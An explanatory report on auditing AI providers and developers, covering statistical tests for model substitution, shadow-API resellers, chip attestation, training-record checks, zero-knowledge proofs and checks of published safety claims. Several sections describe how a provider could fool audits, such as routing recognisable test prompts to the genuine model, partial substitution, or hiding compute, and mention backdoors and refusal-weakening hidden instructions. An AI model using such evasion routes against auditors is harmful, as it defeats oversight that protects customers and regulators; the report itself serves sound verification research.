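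In another survey, *AgentProv* (2026) checked 75 endpoints on OpenRouter for hidden instructions. Providers usually report how many tokens a request contained, and an auditor can count the tokens in her own message with the model's published software. If the reported count exceeds hers by a constant amount, this suggests that the provider added text. The survey found a surplus at nine endpoints. The largest was 25 tokens, enough for a short instruction, but five of the nine had a surplus of one token, which may be only a difference in formatting.

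*DiFR* (2025) compared four providers of Llama 3.1 8B with reference copies. Groq's answers were close to the reference, while Hyperbolic's, Cerebras's and DeepInfra's differed more. In the 2024 audit, Groq's endpoint for the same model had failed on programming tasks and DeepInfra's had passed every test. The providers may have changed their software in between, or the two methods may be sensitive to different things. *DiFR* warns that a high divergence score can result from heavy rounding of the weights or from a harmless difference in the template used to format the conversation.

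These differences can affect customers. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports that providers of the same open model can differ considerably in quality, and that the differences depend on the task and change over time. An endpoint that passes a test may therefore fail it months later.

### Questions that look ordinary

Providers can easily recognise the two-sample test, because few customers ask a service to continue the same unfinished Wikipedia sentence ten times. A provider that noticed the test could send those requests to the genuine model and all other requests to a cheaper one.

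Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a method that instead sends ordinary questions, like those real users ask, and sends each only once. The auditor has the reference model answer each question many times on her own computers.

The tester scores every answer by how unlikely its words are under the reference model. At each point in a text, the model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the logarithm of the average rank of the answer's tokens. She then ranks the endpoint's answer among the reference answers by score, breaking ties at random. If 30 of 100 reference answers score lower, its position r is 0.30.

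If the endpoint runs the reference model, its answer is simply one more answer from the same source, so r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Across many questions, the positions should be spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here n is the number of questions and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest position. With four questions, evenly spread positions would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Observed positions of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 give ω² = 0.02. Positions of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give ω² = 0.61, and a value that high would occur in fewer than one in twenty audits of an endpoint running the declared model. A real audit would use many more questions.

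In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Zhu and colleagues report that the test detected more substitutions than Gao and colleagues' test with the same number of queries. The substitutions they tried were lower precision, further training, hidden instructions that weaken a model's refusals, and complete replacement. However, the test requires the reference model's rankings, so only an auditor who has that model's weights can use it.

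### Where text runs out

A provider can also save money by replacing only some of the answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes the result as a mixture:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

P is the distribution of the claimed model's answers, R is the distribution of the substitute's answers, and ε is the share of requests that the substitute answers. The MMD is a squared distance, so it is proportional to the square of ε. If a provider replaces one answer in ten, the MMD is a hundredth of its value under complete replacement, and the auditor needs far more samples to distinguish it from chance. Alder's busy-hour router would be hard to detect this way even though Alder isn't trying to hide it.

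*API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual odd answers. It first corrects for anything that makes the whole batch slightly more or less predictable, as an honest difference in settings might. It then counts the answers that are still very unlikely for the claimed model, and flags the endpoint if there are more than honest configurations produce. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) studies companies that pass requests on to other providers' models. It also estimates the share of replaced answers and searches a pool of candidates for the most likely substitute.

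Small changes to a model are hard to detect even when every answer comes from the changed model. When Cai and colleagues ran the two-sample test on 8-bit copies of smaller models, it detected them less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5% of the time, which is no better than the false alarm rate.

Researchers have found log-probabilities to be stronger evidence than text. They show how likely the model was to produce each token it wrote, and reveal small changes that may not be visible in the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, detected a single step of fine-tuning by requesting one token at a time and averaging the log-probabilities. Their method costs about a thousandth as much as earlier ones, so an auditor could compare an endpoint with its own earlier results every day.

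But the provider decides whether to supply log-probabilities. Of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, four did not: Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Mistral and Nebius. A dishonest provider can also return genuine values for requests it suspects are part of an audit. Log-probabilities therefore work very well for catching careless or unannounced changes but are less dependable against a provider that expects to be tested. Cai and colleagues suggest hardware attestation for stronger proof, but attestation requires the provider's cooperation.

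### One model, several honest configurations

The more sensitive a test is, the more often it detects differences that nobody should object to. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious this problem is for coding agents, services in which a model reads, edits and runs code for a programmer. The provider can switch the model's step-by-step reasoning on or off, add instructions or use an official lower-precision release, and still be serving the model it promised.

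Lu and colleagues ran the genuine Qwen3.5-27B in nine reasonable configurations and audited it with six published methods. All six flagged an honest provider in at least one configuration. With reasoning switched off, the tests by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues rejected the honest service every time. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the mistakes they repeat at the edge of their knowledge, flagged 67.5% of honest services that used one of the reasoning settings.

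A test that compares a service with one fixed configuration checks for any difference, so collecting more data makes it more likely to flag an honest provider that uses a different configuration. When Lu and colleagues used their evidence this way, the false accusation rate rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as they increased the audit from one batch of tasks to four.

A looser threshold doesn't solve the problem either. In three of the honest configurations, the model behaved less like its default version than three altered models did, one of which had lost its training to refuse harmful requests. A threshold loose enough to pass every honest service caught only about a quarter of the substitutes.

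*CertClaim* therefore makes the permitted configurations part of the claim. The auditor lists them, measures the genuine model in each, and then asks whether any one of them can explain all the evidence about the service. Suppose that Alder permits a fast mode and a reasoning mode for Kestrel, and the auditor has two kinds of evidence:

| p-value for a match with | Fast mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
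| The way the agent works through tasks | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| Answers to separate test questions | 0.002 | 0.40 |

No single mode explains both kinds of evidence. The agent's way of working fits the fast mode and the test answers fit the reasoning mode, so an auditor who looked at each kind separately would find an innocent explanation for each. The auditor takes the smallest p-value in each column and doubles it, because she has looked at two kinds of evidence. She gets 0.004 for the fast mode and 0.002 for the reasoning mode, both below 0.05, so she rejects Alder's claim.

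This protects honest providers because an accusation requires every permitted configuration to fail, including the one they use. That configuration fails a valid test at most 5% of the time, so the false accusation rate can't exceed 5%, however different the other configurations are.

Lu and colleagues tested the method in 18 settings, with three open models and five closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. *CertClaim* kept false accusations within the limit in all 18. The best of the six older methods did so in 12, and Gao and colleagues' test did so in one. When Lu and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of honest audits would fail, *CertClaim* caught 97% of substitutes on average. It was weakest on merged models, which blend the claimed model's weights with those of a close relative. When an older version of one model, Devstral, made up a quarter or less of the blend, the agent's behaviour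 changed less than it did under the permitted configurations, and every method did badly.

The guarantee depends on the list of honest settings, which Lu and colleagues compiled from public information. A provider that used an honest setting missing from the list could still be falsely accused. An agreed list in the certificate would be safer. Lu and colleagues also assume that the provider keeps the same configuration throughout the audit, which is doubtful for a company that adjusts its service every week.

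### Image generators

*FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) starts from such an agreement. While the provider is cooperating, the auditor collects about 100,000 images from the certified generator and trains a verifier on them. The verifier filters out most of what an image shows and examines the faint noise the generator leaves. It learns to reject slightly altered copies of the certified images, so the auditor doesn't need examples from other generators. The auditor then sets the rejection threshold so that the verifier wrongly rejects 1% of images from the certified generator.

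After certification, it can judge a service from a single picture:

| Change by the provider | Detected from one image |
|---|---|
| Generator from a different family | 99% |
| Differently trained version of StyleGAN | 96% |
| Different version of Stable Diffusion | 93% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 4-bit weights | 98% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 6-bit weights | 86% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 with half the processing steps | 81% |

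So the most thorough way of cutting costs is also the easiest to detect. An auditor who checks many images needs a lower false alarm rate. At a rate of 0.1%, the verifier detects a different version of Stable Diffusion only 62% of the time when it checks a single image. Averaging the scores of five images raises this to 98%, if all five came from the same generator.

*FARE* treats any undeclared change as a violation, including a new method of compressing the finished pictures. Yao and Juarez point out that the verifier can't tell whether a change was benign or malicious. They didn't test *FARE* on a commercial service that changes over time, and its results depend on the provider showing the auditor the genuine generator at the start.

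### Closed and resold models

Nobody outside Alder has a copy of a closed model such as Kestrel. An auditor can use Alder's endpoint as the reference when she checks another company that resells Kestrel. If the two match, the reseller is probably honest, but she still doesn't know whether Alder's endpoint runs the model that the laboratory tested in May. To check that, she would need answers that the laboratory stored at the time and a record of the settings.

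Zhang and colleagues found 17 resellers that operate without the developer's permission, which they call shadow APIs. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The services attract customers with lower prices or with access from countries where the developer doesn't sell. Only one of the 17 had a valid company registration.

Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints from three of these services with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a model a few chosen questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. On two services, the answers from endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

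To measure the tool's error rates, they built six endpoints, three honest and three dishonest. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions, while Gao and colleagues' test missed almost 19%. At a 3% error rate, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints would be expected to fail by chance. But Lu and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 14.6% for LLMmap on honest coding services, even in their default configuration. At that rate, chance would account for three or four of the eleven failures.

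In four of the eleven mismatches, the tool identified a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller would have little reason to supply a more expensive model than the one ordered, so these cases may be errors by the tool, or the reseller may not have cared which model it supplied. The GPT-5 endpoints that resembled a small open model are much harder to explain innocently.

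Studying a model through a reseller can also lead researchers to publish false findings about its developer. Zhang and colleagues sent disguised harmful requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a scale where higher means more harmful, the answers scored 0.90 through Google's own service and about 0.67 through the resellers. A safety researcher using a reseller would have reported that Google's model was safer than it was.

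### An undeclared base model

A company may also sell another developer's model as its own. Suppose a company called Birch downloads an open model called Linnet, trains it further on programming tasks and sells the result as Heron, "our own coding model". That description might be true of the last stage of training, but many customers would think Birch built the whole model. They might then not consider whether Heron shares the weaknesses they already know Linnet has.

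An equality test can't show whether Heron descends from Linnet. Heron's answers will differ from Linnet's because Birch trained the model further, so the test will detect a difference either way. A provenance test has to measure whether Heron is closer to Linnet than an unrelated model would be.

Fingerprints are more promising for tracing Heron's origins. Lu and colleagues criticise fingerprinting because an altered copy of a model usually remains nearest to the original, so the tool wrongly accepts it as genuine, but this closeness helps when the aim is to identify the original. Gao and colleagues found that models from one family tend to produce similar answers, even when their sizes differ. But some generations of OpenAI's GPT models produced very different answers, so a large difference doesn't rule out a common origin.

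Similar answers don't prove descent either. Birch could have built a separate model and trained it on text written by Linnet, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which such imitations were hard to tell from the original. Token counts might help, because if Heron's endpoint splits unusual words into tokens exactly as Linnet does, Birch at least used the same tokenizer. To learn much more, an investigator would have to compare the two models' weights, which Birch can refuse to hand over unless someone has the legal power to demand them.

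### What a positive result proves

Failing one of these tests is good evidence that an endpoint's answers differed from the reference on those prompts and days. The cause could be a cheaper model, rounded weights, added instructions, a faulty setting or a conversation template with one extra token. Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" only when a service sells one model and its fingerprint matches another. Even then, they say the match does not prove which model is running or what the operator intended. Only the provider's internal records could establish intent.

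A difference in answers also does not measure harm. On a set of programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints correlated only moderately with the gap in their accuracy, accounting for about 39% of the variation.

Customers can suffer harm even when the identity test finds nothing wrong. The fingerprinting tool LLMmap recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash as the correct model at all three resellers that Zhang and colleagues tested. On a set of medical exam questions, however, the model scored 83.8% through Google's own service and about 37% through each reseller.

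## Can a developer prove what it trained and served without revealing the model?

Alder has good reason to withhold the internal records that would settle which model answered a request, because they would expose Kestrel's weights. Several groups of researchers have therefore designed ways for a developer to prove facts about its records while keeping the weights secret. In most of these designs, the developer commits to its weights, records its work as it goes, and lets a checker test random samples of the record.

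A cryptographic commitment is usually a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file of any size. If one weight in a model's file changes, the whole string changes. Nobody can recover the weights from the string or find a second file with the same string. Alder can therefore publish Kestrel's hash without revealing the weights, and can't later claim that it meant a different model.

### One answer from Kestrel

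The check of a single answer could work as follows:

1. In May, the laboratory computes a hash for each of Kestrel's layers, the stages through which a model processes text. It combines them into one overall hash and publishes that with its test result.
2. In September, a customer asks Kestrel a question. Alder's servers save the question, the settings, the answer and the intermediate numbers that pass between certain groups of layers.
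3. Alder sends the customer hashes of these records. If it changes the records afterwards, they will no longer match the hashes.
4. The checker picks this answer at random and chooses a group of layers to test.
5. In a protected area of a chip in Alder's data centre, a program loads those layers and confirms that they match the hash from May. It then feeds in the saved numbers, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the saved output. Only a pass or a fail leaves the chip.

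Alder would fail the check if it had answered with the June version. The June weights don't match the May hash, and loading the May weights for the check would produce different numbers from those Alder had saved.

The check covers only what the laboratory has committed to, so an answer from Kestrel with its biology filter turned off would still pass. Detecting that change would require the laboratory to commit also to the filter, the hidden instructions and the router, and Alder to record what each of them did.

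### How many answers to check

Recomputing every answer would be expensive, but a random sample is usually enough. If a share q of the answers came from another model, n random checks catch at least one of them with this probability:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Each check has a probability of 1 − q of picking an honest answer, and the provider goes undetected only if all n checks do. With q = 1% and n = 300, the probability of catching at least one substitution is about 95%. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many answers Alder served, so 300 work as well for a billion answers as for a million. Rarer substitutions take more checks, about 3,000 for the same confidence at q = 0.1%.

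Recomputation is much better than comparing batches of answers from outside, because it tests each answer separately. If Alder's router sent one answer in ten to the smaller model, checking 29 answers would give a 95% chance of catching it.

The formula assumes the provider can't predict which answers the checker will choose, so the checker should choose only after the provider has sent its hashes.

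It also assumes that the provider logs every answer. If Alder logs only the answers it computed honestly, checking the log will never find the others. Customers can help by keeping the hash that arrives with each answer and asking for checks themselves, since Alder can't drop an answer from its log if the customer holds the hash.

The last assumption is that the checker recognises every mismatch. If it detects only half of the substituted answers, the probability that 300 checks catch at least one falls from 95% to 78%. The checker may also fail honest answers by mistake. If it wrongly fails 1% of them, an honest provider has a 95% chance of failing at least one check in 300. To keep that risk to 1%, it can wrongly fail only about one honest answer in 30,000.

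### Why honest calculations disagree

Such a low false alarm rate is hard to achieve because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Suppose a calculator keeps three digits. It adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds 100.4 to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

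The order in which an AI chip adds numbers slightly changes the result, and that order depends on the chip, the software and sometimes the other requests it is handling. These small differences can change a token when two candidates are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer may then be different. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services and had each model always choose the most likely token. The services' answers never exactly matched those from local copies of the same models.

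A checker can allow for such differences by comparing the intermediate numbers and accepting small errors. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, do this in AFTUNE, their system for checking both fine-tuning and served answers. They calculate a relative error:

error = size of (recomputed − recorded) ÷ size of recorded

The size of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. If Alder recorded 3 and 4 and the checker gets 3.003 and 4.004, the difference has a size of 0.005 and the record has a size of 5, so the error is 0.005/5, or 0.1%. The check fails if the error is above an agreed tolerance.

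The tolerance has to be larger than the rounding errors in an honest computation and smaller than any change a cheat would want to make. To find out whether such a tolerance exists, Jin and colleagues calculated the smallest changes to the intermediate numbers that would alter a model's output. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, many of these changes were about as small as the rounding errors, so no tolerance could reliably separate them. A 32-bit format made the rounding errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, which left a clear gap between them and the changes that would alter the output.

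Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32 bits for checking served answers, which doubles the memory a model's weights need. They also point out that a provider would have trouble exploiting the 16-bit format in practice, because it would have to solve a difficult optimisation problem before the customer noticed a delay, but they don't treat this as a guarantee.

Recording the intermediate numbers made language models 4% to 15% slower to respond. Each request produced 0.8 to 3.8 megabytes of records, and checking a request's records took 6 to 27 seconds. At one megabyte each, 100 million requests a day would produce 100 terabytes of records daily. Jin and colleagues count each request as one pass through the model, but a chatbot makes a pass for every token it writes, so long answers would probably need more storage.

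The other solution is to make the chips add numbers in a fixed order, so that honest results match exactly and the checker needs no tolerance. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured the slowdown this caused when training a model with seven billion parameters on eight H100 chips. Training took 1.6% longer with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% longer with texts of 8,192. Large training runs often divide each layer among several chips as well. For big transfers between those chips, the available ways of fixing the order cut the transfer speed by 64% to 89%.

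Exact matching also makes hardware faults look like cheating, because chips occasionally produce a wrong result without anyone noticing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would happen 100 to 1,000 times in a run of ten million chip-hours. A verifier cannot tell from a single wrong result whether a fault or a person caused it.

### Attestation by the chip

The protected area in the last step of Kestrel's check is a trusted execution environment (TEE). The chip keeps the computer's operator from reading or changing what runs inside the TEE. It also hashes the software that starts there and signs the hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation.

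A provider can run its whole service this way. If the software hashes the model's weights as it loads them, and the attestation includes the hash, any customer can compare that hash with the one from May. The customer also sends a random number for the chip to sign, so that Alder can't reuse an old attestation.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using TEEs to show that the deployed model is the one that was tested. The laboratory would test Kestrel inside a TEE, Alder would serve it from one, and the two attestations would have to contain the same hash. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) says such hardware could also hide the test questions from the developer, which then couldn't train its model to pass them. Researchers have already built a prototype with existing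 chips.

An attestation is useful only if someone knows what the software with that hash does. If Alder's software forwarded easy questions to a smaller model on another machine, the attestation would still be genuine. Cai and colleagues therefore call for open-source serving software and a reliable way to distribute or verify the models' hashes. They also note that attestation requires customers to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

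The cost is modest, at least for small models. Cai and colleagues served Llama 3 8B from a single H100 with and without a TEE:

| Measurement | Without TEE | With TEE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, 64 simultaneous requests | 971 | 943 | 3% |
| Tokens per second, one request | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Delay before first token, 64 simultaneous requests | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Delay before first token, one request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |

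The largest models don't fit on one chip. In 16-bit form, the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 11 H100s. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that the TEEs on AI chips didn't yet support work divided among several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would.

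The other doubt is whether TEEs are secure enough. The TEE sits in the data centre of the company it is supposed to constrain, and that company can take its time looking for weaknesses. Like Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips can withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. A company that only wants to reduce its serving costs is a much weaker opponent. To save some computing time, it would have to defeat the manufacturer's security and keep its own engineers quiet. TEEs therefore seem more promising for commercial services than for treaties between rival states.

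### Repeating part of the training

Attestation can prove which weights Alder serves, but Alder also makes claims about how it produced them. To support those claims, it can save the training data, the settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the model made at intervals during training. A checker then picks a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the result with the saved copy. Researchers call this kind of record a proof of training data. Shavit's training transcripts have the same purpose.

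Checking a sample of a training run is fairly cheap. Merlin, Alder's smaller model, took 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Repeating 1% of that training would take 62,500 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or $125,000 if an H100 costs $2 an hour.

The checker also has to examine both ends of the record. Unless Alder proves that the first checkpoint contained only random numbers, it could have started with a model it had already trained in secret. The hash of the last checkpoint must match that of the model on sale. In Kestrel's case, this comparison would have revealed the mistake in Alder's compute declaration, because a record of the main run would have ended in April, before the reinforcement learning, and its final hash would not have matched the model the laboratory tested in May.

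The check also has to run on someone's computers. Alder won't send its checkpoints to the regulator's machines, and the regulator has no reason to trust Alder's. Scher and Thiergart suggest a data centre that both sides trust but call this "a tall order".

Jin and colleagues use a TEE on an ordinary processor in the provider's data centre. The TEE is much too slow to do all the computation. Training a small image model entirely inside it took 31 times as long as usual, and large language models wouldn't fit in its 16 gigabytes of memory.

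AFTUNE therefore trains on normal AI chips and uses the TEE only for checks. It divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few training steps. The provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer. The TEE can then rerun one block without loading the rest of the model. Each block's output is the next block's input, so the blocks form a chain that starts from the customer's data and the published hash of the original model.

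Jin and colleagues calculated how often random checks would catch various kinds of cheating during the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Cheating by the provider | Blocks checked | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5% of all blocks | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5% of all blocks | 87.3% |
| Replaces a tenth of the training data | 20% of all blocks | 35.9% |
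| Replaces a tenth of the training data | 10% of blocks that receive data | 97.8% |
| Alters a tenth of the weights at one step | 50% of all blocks | 50.0% |

Skipping steps changes a large share of the blocks, so a few checks are enough to detect it. Altering some of the weights at one step may change only one block, and the checker has to find that block. Checking a few blocks therefore works reasonably well for compute declarations, since nobody can hide millions of chip-hours in one block. It protects less well against an employee who plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the model sees a certain trigger.

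If the checker picks a block that the backdoor altered, the backdoor should be obvious. Jin and colleagues altered four layers of Llama 3.1 8B with two known backdoor methods and found large errors in both affected blocks. They expect no false alarms for skipped steps, substituted models or replaced data, because these cause mismatches that don't depend on rounding. For altered weights, they consider false alarms unlikely but report no measured rate.

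Fine-tuning took 11% to 28% longer for a model with 14 billion parameters and 18% to 36% longer for Llama 3.1 8B, depending on block size. These figures are for a simple method of updating the weights. With AdamW, which keeps more information about earlier steps, the overhead for Llama in one configuration rose from 21% to 33%.

The records are also large. With medium-sized blocks, the 14-billion-parameter model produced 206 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, or about ten terabytes for 100,000 examples. The provider can save full copies of the model less often and recreate the missing ones when needed, but the recreated copies must match the originals exactly. Nobody has yet shown that AFTUNE would be affordable for the original training of a frontier model, which uses far more data.

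### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a statement is true, without revealing anything else. Alder could use one to prove that the weights with the May hash produced a particular answer. The customer could check the proof without seeing the weights and without trusting either Alder or its chip manufacturer.

The difficulty is that the proofs are slow and expensive to produce. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the fastest earlier system for language models needs up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Another system takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning. They also cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a whole training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. The earlier systems also use exact arithmetic, whereas the chips round their results, so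 the proofs cover a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design that they expect to slow training by less than 10%. Before training, the developer commits to its data, starting weights and a precise description of one training step. It then proves that it can carry out that step correctly on examples the auditor chose at random. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate numbers per layer at every step.

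When the auditor later challenges a step, the developer repeats it on its ordinary chips, and the proof confirms a random sample of the results. With 4,605 samples, the probability of missing an error that affects 1% of the numbers is about 10⁻²⁰. Reaching the same probability for an error that affects 0.1% of the numbers takes 46,052 samples.

A developer could invent consistent records for training that never took place, and hashes alone couldn't rule this out. The design therefore includes network taps, devices that hash the traffic between servers. The taps also help detect undeclared training. If Alder ran more steps than it declared, there would be too many exchanges between servers. If it trained on twice as much data as it declared, half of the steps would use examples missing from the committed dataset, and seven random checks would have about a 99% chance of catching this.

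Each proof could also include a running total of the compute used, which must stay below a limit the developer declared at the start. The European Commission could then know that a run had stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP without learning how the model works.

For a $100 million training run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, the estimated overhead is 2% to 10%, which at the top end is slightly more than the single-digit overhead in the headline claim. Most of the overhead comes from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order. Producing the proofs would add only about 0.3%, because the auditor would request thousands of small proofs and very few large ones. Proving one complete training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost $14,000.

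These figures are a forecast. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the cost of the fixed order on a seven-billion-parameter model, but they estimated most of the rest. They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, or around the middle of 2029, and list 13 problems that researchers must first solve:

| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Proofs | A faster way to check multiplications of large tables of rounded numbers; a cheaper check of each multiplication and addition; a first proof of the backward calculation that adjusts a language model's weights |
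| Repeatable arithmetic | A faster fixed-order version of the calculation that relates tokens to one another; exact descriptions of how each type of chip rounds |
| Independent evidence | An open-source network tap that is fast enough; a fixed way to match network traffic to recorded numbers; evidence from connections inside a server; a test that distinguishes hardware faults from cheating |
| Coverage | Mixture-of-experts models; reinforcement learning; training in several data centres at once |
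| Software | A converter that turns ordinary training code into the required description |

They consider the proof of the backward calculation the riskiest part, and say they would have to redesign the whole protocol if it fails. Their target for a first demonstration is a model with one million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. A three-year schedule that includes this step seems optimistic.

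The design doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which several leading developers use, or reinforcement learning, the stage that Alder left out of Kestrel's declaration. A proof of Kestrel's main run would only have confirmed the figure that Alder filed in Brussels.

### Hardware receipts

Petrie and colleagues propose counting computation in the hardware itself, by sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data would enter and leave through this processor. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret key used to sign the processor's statements. They call the combination a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The design would be open source so that rival countries could inspect it.

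Whenever the AI chip produced a result, such as an update to part of a model, the guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt recording how much computation went into it. The next chip to use that result would add its own computation. The processors could calculate the total for the finished model by following the receipts back to the random numbers that training started from.

Suppose three groups of chips contributed 3.0, 3.5 and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to Merlin. The processors would add these to get 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and issue a final receipt showing only that Merlin took less than 10²⁵ FLOP. They would have to track each contribution, because if two groups used the result of a third, simple addition would count the third group's work twice.

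Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could hide computation in the training data. If the text that another model wrote for Merlin entered the enclosures as an ordinary file, the receipts would leave out the computation used to write it, as if the text came from a book, and Merlin would wrongly appear to be below the European threshold. They think the problem can probably be solved. One way might be to require receipts for the data too, but a human author can't supply one.

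Published estimates of when such hardware could be ready differ widely. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years, including manufacture, certification and installation throughout data centres. The estimates differ partly because a tested add-on is a much smaller project than a new certified chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible but warn that early versions may have to compromise on security. They also expect inspectors to visit the devices from time to time.

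### Work kept outside the proof

Every method here covers only the work a developer submits to it, so a developer's proofs can all be valid while it hides other work. Alder could prove each step of Merlin's training and secretly train another model on rented chips. It could also offer an attested endpoint to the public and serve its business customers from machines without attestation.

Receipts could narrow this gap inside a known data centre. Petrie and colleagues would use them for compute accounting, with a receipt for everything that a group of chips did. The guarantee processors could also confirm when the chips were idle. An auditor could then establish that none of those chips had trained an undeclared model. Chips without a guarantee processor would produce no receipts, so the auditor would have to find them by other means.

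Served models raise the same difficulty, because a developer can run many copies and, as Scher and Thiergart point out, monitoring a deployed model requires knowing about every copy in use. They suggest securing a data centre so that the weights can't leave, then monitoring it closely. This would not help with a copy that Alder had moved elsewhere before the monitoring began.

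## What does the public record show about promised safety measures?

Cryptographic records and attested chips help only an auditor who can persuade a developer to install them. Everyone else must rely on what developers publish, such as safety policies, system cards, release notes and replies to journalists. Outsiders have compared these documents and found missed deadlines, contradictions and promises that companies later weakened. They have been much less successful at determining whether a promised safeguard was running.

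### Checking one promise

Suppose Alder's safety policy contains this sentence: "We test every model for biological risks before release and protect it with strong filters." An auditor could check it in five steps:

1. She splits the sentence into separate claims. Alder tested the model, the test came before the release, the tested model is the one on sale, and the filters are strong.
2. She decides what evidence would count before she looks for any. For the timing, she wants a dated test report and a dated release announcement. For the third claim, she wants matching hashes or a statement that the weights didn't change. "Strong" has no agreed meaning, so she marks the last claim as untestable unless Alder has published a measure, such as the share of dangerous requests that the filters block.
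3. She collects Alder's public documents and saves dated copies, because Alder may edit the pages later. She finds the laboratory's report from May and a release note from June that says Kestrel now helps with more chemistry homework.
4. She scores each claim. The documents support the first two. The release note counts against the third, since it suggests that staff changed the model after the test.
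5. She sends Alder her findings and asks for a reply before she publishes. Alder answers that the change was too small to need a new test.

Google gave a similar answer in 2026 to the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, according to Gallagher's article for the group, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. On 12 February Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had carried out additional ones.

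A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. The dates and scores fit that suspicion but don't prove it, because a mode that spends more computation on each answer can score higher with the same weights, as OpenAI's o3 preview did. Google's reply was still useful because it turned the vague question of whether Google had tested enough into the factual question of which model was running.

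### Claims that outsiders can't check

Many published claims can't be tested because developers release too little information. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and assessed whether an outsider could validate each one using only the information released with it. A six-field rubric measured whether someone else could reproduce each claim. Only 13 of the 61 claims (21%) were directly verifiable.

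Chaudhury found three main causes of failure, including ambiguous wording, as in Alder's "strong filters", and incomplete descriptions of the test procedure. If Alder states that Kestrel refuses 99% of dangerous requests, an outsider also needs to know which requests Alder used, how often it tried each one and who judged the answers.

The third cause was lack of access to the developer's test environment. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives a pass rate of 80% on simulated attacks against computer networks. The card lists all 15 scenarios, of which the model passed 12, so readers can check the percentage. But to repeat the test, an outsider would need the simulated networks, which OpenAI built itself.

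Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and its sample of 61 claims is small. Even if those claims were a random sample of all the claims developers publish, the true share that is verifiable could be from about 13% to 33%. A claim that fails the rubric may also still be true.

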